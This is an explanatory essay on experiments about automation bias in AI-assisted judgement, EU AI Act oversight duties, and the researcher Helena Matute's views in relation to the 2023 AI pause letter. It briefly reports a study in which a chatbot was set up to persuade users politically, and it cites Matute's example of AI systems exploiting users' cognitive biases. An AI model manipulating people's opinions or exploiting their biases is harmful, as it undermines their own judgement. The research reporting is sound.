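Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite two figures that seem to support the worry, but the figures measure different things. Officials reportedly disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, yet in a 2015 report only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi had classed as high risk went on to reoffend. The 18% covers only high-risk inmates, while the 3.2% seems to cover all assessments, and officials may often have had good reason to agree. A second person also has to approve any change to RisCanvi's estimate, which may discourage some officials from changing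 it.

Agudo and colleagues built a simplified version of the confirm-or-modify routine to see how it affects people's judgement. They recruited 150 people from Spain, none chosen for legal expertise, to judge three defendants accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. Each case came with seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

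Half of the participants saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own final judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or modified it. People could answer "high", "medium" or "low".

In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people judged correctly before seeing its assessment, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. This is good evidence that a wrong assessment does harm, but it doesn't show that judging first protects people, because those who judged first had not yet seen the error. After they saw it, many who had been right abandoned their answer, and 43.2% of the group decided correctly. Among people who saw the AI's assessment first, 34.2% decided correctly, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

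Oddly, they did not abandon it for the AI's answer. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, so by the usual measure there was little automation bias. The explanation lies in the third option. Subtracting the people who were right and the people who agreed with the AI leaves those who chose "medium":

| Decision with the wrong assessment on screen | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
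|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 | 32 |
| Same as the AI | 15 | 10 |
| "Medium" | 35 | 32 |
| Total | 76 | 74 |

The AI's wrong answer convinced few people, but it left 67 undecided. That is an understandable reaction to an adviser that has been right twice and whose error rate nobody has mentioned. It would still matter in a prison, where an inmate whose file clearly points to low risk would end up with a medium rating. Counting how often officials agree with the system would not reveal this problem.

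Experiment 2 was larger, with 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so anyone reading a case should have known the answer. Participants gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100.

When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and those who had seen it put it at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The AI's error shifted the averages by nine or ten points, a noticeable change but far too small to reverse the verdict.

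In Experiment 2, judging first again failed to protect people from the AI's errors when they decided with its help. With the AI's assessment on screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three wrong-AI cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. About a fifth to a quarter of each group accepted a wrong assessment at least once. The remaining participants, nearly half, never accepted one but chose "medium" at least once. The nine-point advantage for judging first in Experiment 1 might have been a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm, but in Experiment 2 the advantage shrank to under two points.

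In Experiment 1, seeing the AI's correct advice first raised the share of people who got both of the other cases right from 35.1% to 63.2%. In Experiment 2, the benefit was no longer significant. Agudo and colleagues take this to mean that correct support is less useful than it seems, while wrong support is seriously harmful. However, the cases in Experiment 2 may have been so clear that people didn't need good advice.

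Some earlier studies gave more encouraging results. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less often, although it still influenced them somewhat. Having people answer first may help in some tasks, but it is not a dependable safeguard.

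Agudo and colleagues go further and propose reversing the roles. A person would decide first, without the AI, and the AI would then give a second opinion to catch human mistakes. If the two disagreed, a third party, such as an external auditor or a committee, would make the final decision. The person who decided first could no longer change their answer to "medium" after seeing the AI's, as participants could in the experiments.

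Agudo and colleagues have not tested the proposal. The third party would see the AI's answer too and could be influenced by it like anyone else, unless the procedure hid which answer was the AI's. The proposal would also be expensive, because it needs a person for every case and more people for disputed ones, whereas public bodies often adopt these systems to get through more cases with fewer staff. Agudo and colleagues might reply that some decisions are unsuited to automation anyway, since a court's decision has to be fair and open to correction as well as accurate. They also point out that people currently credit the algorithm when it succeeds and blame the human supervisor when it fails.

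### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort by comparison. Vicente and Matute tested several warnings in their 2026 experiments, which reused the tissue task and an AI that got every critical sample wrong.

In Experiment 1, 175 students worked with the same AI. One group read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute had rounded the true error rate, which was 16.7%. In Experiments 2 and 3, run online with 198 and 243 people, everyone read that AI can help to reduce human error, and the warned groups also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

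| Error rate on critical samples | AI on | After the AI went off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Experiment 1, no information | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Experiment 3, general warning | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 0.35 | 0.24 |
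| Experiment 3, worked alone | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The wording made a difference in Experiment 1. While the AI was on, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer than half as many errors as people who read nothing. The "80% correct" group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The difference between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group was significant only in the second half of the AI phase, when the uninformed group was following the AI more than before and the "20% wrong" group was not. After the AI was turned off, the three groups no longer differed significantly.

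The phrase "20% wrong" may make people look harder at each image. It seems unlikely that the warning worked by telling them something they didn't know. At the end, the uninformed students guessed on average that the AI had been wrong 22.3% of the time, which was closer to the truth than either informed group's guess, yet they had followed it the most. People can evidently have a good idea of how often an adviser is wrong and still fail to act on it when they see a wrong answer.

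In Experiment 2, even a general warning with no figures roughly halved the error rate, both while the AI was on and after it was turned off. Later, 93% of the warned participants reported having noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others.

The same warning had a much weaker effect in Experiment 3. With the AI on, warned participants had an error rate of 0.32, compared with 0.35 for unwarned participants and 0.04 for people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning helped once the AI was off, because unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had worked alone throughout, while warned participants did not.

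That inference is weak because warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly, and that comparison is the one that tests whether the warning worked. The warned group's error rate of 0.15 was also still more than twice that of people who had never used the AI. That difference was non-significant only after a strict correction for the many comparisons in the analysis.

The three experiments together give stronger evidence than Experiment 3 alone that a warning helps after the AI is turned off. In each experiment, the warned group's error rate at that stage was 9 to 14 percentage points lower than the unwarned group's. The benefit while the AI is on looks less reliable. It was 16 points in Experiment 1 for the best wording, about 13 in Experiment 2 and only 3 in Experiment 3. Experiments 2 and 3 used the same warning, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

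Warnings also failed to stop the AI's error from spreading to the evenly mixed images. In Experiment 2, warned participants classified 59% of these images in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 66% for unwarned participants, a difference that could be due to chance. Experiment 1 was a weak test of this because the error hardly spread even in the uninformed group, which classified 54% of the images in that direction, close to guessing.

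A warning can also make people too sceptical. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people became less willing to trust a fair model after reading a warning about bias. Vicente and Matute's own experiments could not have detected much harm of this kind, because participants could classify nearly every image without help and so lost nothing by ignoring the AI. With a scan that a doctor finds difficult but an AI usually reads correctly, the same scepticism might lead the doctor to miss a diagnosis.

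In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. A short notice beforehand that such models can be set up to persuade and may present one side of an issue reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. It did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

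This result is stronger than Experiment 3's, perhaps because the notice gave people a motive to suspect, whereas the simulated diagnostic AI was only fallible. But warnings about motives don't always work. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 9.1 points even when they knew it would try to persuade them, and the disclosure did not detectably weaken the effect. That may be welcome, since the AI was relying on evidence against the theories. A good warning should make people resist bad advice but leave them open to good advice, and most of these experiments measured only the resistance.

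### What EU law requires

Matute has called in the press for AI to be regulated, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Vicente and Matute summarise the article, overseers should be able to understand a system's strengths and limitations, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The Act mentions this tendency, automation bias, by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming it in their paper *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

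These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many in policing, justice and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties would probably apply to a tool like RisCanvi from the 2027 date and to a diagnostic AI like the simulated one from the 2028 date.

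Participants in Matute's courtroom study had everything they needed to override the AI, including a button. Most did override it when it was wrong, but they still made poor decisions. A provider that supplies a "modify" button and counts how often officials press it could therefore appear to meet oversight requirements while the AI's errors still distort decisions.

The requirement to keep overseers aware of their bias resembles the general warning in the tissue experiments, which had an uneven effect. Vicente and Matute suggest stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. This would be easy, but their evidence for that wording comes from one experiment with students. They also object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills it requires. A provider could test whether supervision is adequate before selling a system by adding known errors to its output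 and measuring how often overseers reach the right decision.

The law already partly provides for Agudo and colleagues' third party in one area. *Article 14* forbids anyone to act on certain biometric identifications, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed them. EU or national lawmakers can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate. Where the rule applies, both people still start from the machine's answer, whereas Agudo and colleagues want a human judgement before it.

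## Why did Matute support a pause, and what has she warned about?

Matute has long argued that people trust AI too readily and that society should have controls in place before it takes greater risks with the technology. It is unconfirmed whether she also backed the March 2023 pause letter, and the introduction was too definite in saying she did. Several published accounts of her lectures and interviews describe her views on AI, but none mentions the letter or a halt to training. They do include reasons that could lead someone to support a pause.

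### What the letter asked for

The EU's rules on human oversight cover AI systems in use, while the pause letter concerned the training of new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

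The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and that outside experts audit how well developers followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system meeting them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

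Six months is a short time for all that, and the letter doesn't say what should happen if the protocols aren't ready. It also says that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable, which, taken literally, would justify a much longer halt.

The letter presents the dangers as four questions for society: whether to let machines fill the media with propaganda and falsehoods, whether to automate every job, even the satisfying ones, whether to create nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. People could bring about the first two with tools they fully control, while the other two involve systems that escape control. The list does not include people adopting a machine's mistakes, the subject of Matute's experiments, and the nearest item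 to it is propaganda.

The letter notes that society has held back other technologies, including human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. It also quotes OpenAI's remark that independent review might at some point be important before training future systems, and says that point has come.

### Did she sign it?

The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's website. Matute's name on the list would be good evidence of her support, but not conclusive without some confirmation from her. The letter leaked on social media before its planned release, and the Future of Life Institute admits in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that some people's names were "incorrectly and maliciously added" at that stage. The institute then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

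A signature would not reveal her reasons either. The institute acknowledged that signatories did not all fully agree with it, and for *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed a sample of early signatories about why they had signed. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023) reported that two Spanish scientists, Carles Sierra, director of the AI institute at Spain's national research council, and Pablo Jarillo-Herrero of MIT, signed because they thought the necessary precautions had not been taken. Judging by what Matute had already said about AI, she could have signed for the same reason.

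### Warnings from before ChatGPT

Her two earliest known statements about AI's risks are undated, but their examples suggest that she made both before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. One was a lecture to doctoral students. According to the Universidad de Burgos, she called the robots in films "very, very distant" and spoke instead about systems that already record what people do and use the data to predict behaviour. She praised diagnostic AI, which can draw on more data than any doctor. She also described robots that remind older people to take their medicine and encourage them to go for a walk.

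Matute was worried about work. She said AI would change people's jobs and that "we still haven't decided what we are going to do with the humans". She proposed a calm debate in which psychologists, lawyers, economists, doctors and others would join engineers in working out what such machines would mean for people. They would also need to consider how the machines should look and whether they should show empathy. The university's account includes no experiments of hers that support this.

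Matute went further in *Artificial intelligence at stake*, a piece in the Basque science magazine Elhuyar. She and Gorka Azkune, a computer scientist at the University of the Basque Country, separately answered the same three questions about AI's potential, shortcomings and risks.

Matute's first concern was that AI makes many mistakes and people rely on it too much. She said people should not blindly trust systems that recommend, for example, whom not to hire or whom not to release from prison. She offered no experimental evidence in the interview, but her group later published experiments on this problem, including the courtroom study prompted by Catalonia's prison software.

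Her second concern was what AI systems are designed to achieve. She argued that their objectives are sometimes hidden and often differ from ours, because a company may build a system to maximise its profits. Such a system can refuse mortgages to the most vulnerable people without explaining why, or deny someone health insurance. It can also exploit the cognitive biases of adults and children to get them to click on an advertisement or watch ever more extreme videos. Her research on biases is relevant to the last example, though she didn't cite it.

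A machine can hurt someone without being aware of it, so Matute did not think these worries depended on machines becoming conscious. She agreed with people who dismiss the worries that conscious machines are still a long way off, but she wanted lawmakers to concentrate on the damage and decide who is responsible for it. She also called for special protection for children, and asked whether society could accept constant surveillance, facial recognition in streets and schools, or autonomous weapons.

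One of her remedies is close to a pause. She said we must develop adequate ways to control AI, along with cybersecurity and what the English text calls "extinction mechanisms", before advancing in some areas that could bring greater risk. The English reads like a machine translation, and the phrase almost certainly refers to off-switches. She did not specify how long any delay should last or which systems it should cover.

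Azkune, by contrast, thought that AI was no different from other technologies and that the law should regulate what people use it for. If someone manipulates his political opinions, he said, he doesn't care which technology they use. He thought machines deciding by themselves to do harm was a very distant prospect. Matute also thought conscious machines were a distant prospect, but she wanted controls on the systems themselves, because a badly chosen objective is enough to make them harmful.

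### Warnings since then

On 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB published *The biases of artificial intelligence*, a video of Matute talking about AI's cognitive biases. The video also covers how artificial and natural intelligence differ and how they might relate to each other in the coming decades.

Her clearest use of her own experiments came in October 2023, about six months after the pause letter, when her university announced Vicente and Matute's findings on the inheritance of AI bias. The university warned of a "dangerous loop" in which AI learns errors from records of human decisions and people then learn errors from AI, though the experiments demonstrated only the second step. It called for more research and for evidence-based regulation that covers the psychology of working with AI as well as the technology, but it did not ask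 for a pause. The university wrote the announcement and quoted neither researcher, so it is weaker evidence of Matute's personal views than an interview would be.

She gave a similar message to computer science students in September 2024. In the abstract published by the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, she described AI as a very powerful technology that can do a great deal of good. But she wrote that many studies show it can also do a great deal of harm unless people develop it ethically, for humanity's wellbeing. She argued that auditing the software is therefore not enough, and that someone must also test how AI interacts with its users and influences them. Her own experiments are tests of this kind, although the abstract doesn't single them out.

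In December 2025, Matute spoke in Madrid about scientific misinformation, on a panel that included a researcher in AI ethics. Deusto University's *Deusto at “Science Encounter 25” to tackle scientific misinformation* (2025) does not mention her saying anything about AI. Her clearest comment from 2026 is in her paper on warnings with Lucía Vicente, which criticizes current legislation. She does not appear to have spoken publicly about a pause in either year.

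Nearly all of these warnings concern AI's influence on people's decisions, or the decisions that companies and governments make with it. Her remarks about off-switches and about objectives that differ from ours touch on loss of control, and researchers who fear that AI could overpower humanity also start from the problem of machines with the wrong objectives. But Matute's examples are a refused mortgage and a run of extreme videos, and in both the AI serves the interests of the company that owns it. She does not predict that AI will escape human control altogether, and she does not mention human extinction.

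### The case for a pause in her terms

Her statements can be combined into an argument for a pause that doesn't depend on machines becoming superhuman. An AI system can harm people simply by pursuing the objective it was given. Its users may not notice, because they rely too much on its advice, and some may go on repeating its errors after they stop using it. If so, withdrawing a faulty system would not undo all the harm, so it would be better to find the fault before millions of people use it. A software audit could miss the problem, so researchers would need time to observe people working with the system. In the meantime, developers should hold back from the riskier advances.

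Matute has made most of these points separately, but she does not combine them in any of the interviews or lectures described above to argue for a pause. She might also hesitate over a pause because she thinks AI already makes some diagnoses better than doctors do, and delaying better systems could delay better diagnoses.

### Objections in Spain

The letter quickly drew criticism in Spain. On 4 April, El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) reported that nearly 3,000 prominent people had signed, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had warned that success in AI could be the ruin of the human race. Its headline included the opposing view that slowing development "is not the solution" and the question of how to regulate AI's rise instead.

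The computer scientist Nuria Oliver objected more fully in El País on 3 May. In the English version, *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (ELLIS Alicante, 2023), she urged people to educate themselves and avoid "sensationalistic apocalypticism". She wanted intelligent regulation, aimed at the abusive practices of AI companies and the social harm they cause. She wrote that those companies had gained unprecedented power over the previous decade and had contributed to inequality.

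The letter asked for new regulators, audits and liability as well as a pause, so regulation was not really an alternative to it. The Future of Life Institute had also published policy recommendations on 12 April, three weeks before Oliver's article. Oliver's objection is stronger on priorities, because a halt to training models beyond GPT-4 would have left every existing system running, including any that were already refusing mortgages or recommending extreme videos. Like Matute, Oliver is concerned about present harms and the power of companies. Matute doesn't seem to have replied to her.

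Regulation, however, takes a long time. The AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems will first apply in December 2027, more than four and a half years after the letter. Someone who thought the danger was urgent could reasonably have wanted a pause while lawmakers caught up.

Other Spanish commentators took the letter's concerns seriously. Martínez (2023), in *Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?*, read the proposal as a response to the rapid spread of tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney and the need to manage their risks. He thought AI's threats would be plain to anyone paying even minimal attention.

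The Future of Life Institute published its main reply to its critics on 31 March, before both El Mundo's article and Oliver's. It wrote that it did not expect full agreement on such difficult questions, but that AI was forcing societies to adapt at incredible speed and that many of the world's leading AI scientists had signed despite some disagreement.

### What came of the demand

The laboratories did not pause in 2023, and governments did not require them to. That October, the institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice turned to specific laws, asking the United States for three policies to address AI's current and future harms.

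Two years later, the institute released a new open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*). The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, whereas this one set conditions that might never be met. The newer letter has since gathered about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.
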